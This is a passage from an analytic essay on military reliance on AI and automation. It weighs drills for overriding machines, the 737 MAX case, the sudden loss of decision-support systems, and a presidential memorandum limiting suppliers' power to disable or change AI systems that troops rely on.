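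These proposals are based more on accidents and argument than on trials of the training. A drill would at least reduce fumbling, which was common when people tried to switch off the robot in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment. Instructors should include cases where the machine is right, or trainees will learn that overriding it is always correct.

Drills also can't prepare operators for a function they don't know about. Shannon Beers, another officer whose work Air University summarises, describes how Boeing omitted from the 737 MAX flight manuals an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down. When a faulty sensor triggered it, the pilots faced commands and warnings that nobody had trained them to understand or override.

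Finally, units could prepare for the sudden loss of an AI system. *Ctrl+Alt+Grieve* proposes research and training in "AI-loss resilience". Backup systems and ordinary training can keep a mission going, but the essay argues that they won't help soldiers cope emotionally with losing a system they credit with protecting their friends. It offers no evidence that soldiers would grieve for such a system, so a special grief programme seems premature.

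Practising without the system is easier to justify. If a headquarters switched off its decision-support software for one exercise in ten, without warning, the staff would find out which tasks they could no longer do without it. Commanders could then ask what people had missed about the software, and whether anyone had missed it for reasons other than convenience.

The presidential memorandum addresses one possible cause of a sudden loss. It orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would make surprise updates by a supplier less likely. But the government could still approve an update that soldiers dislike, and an enemy could still destroy the system.
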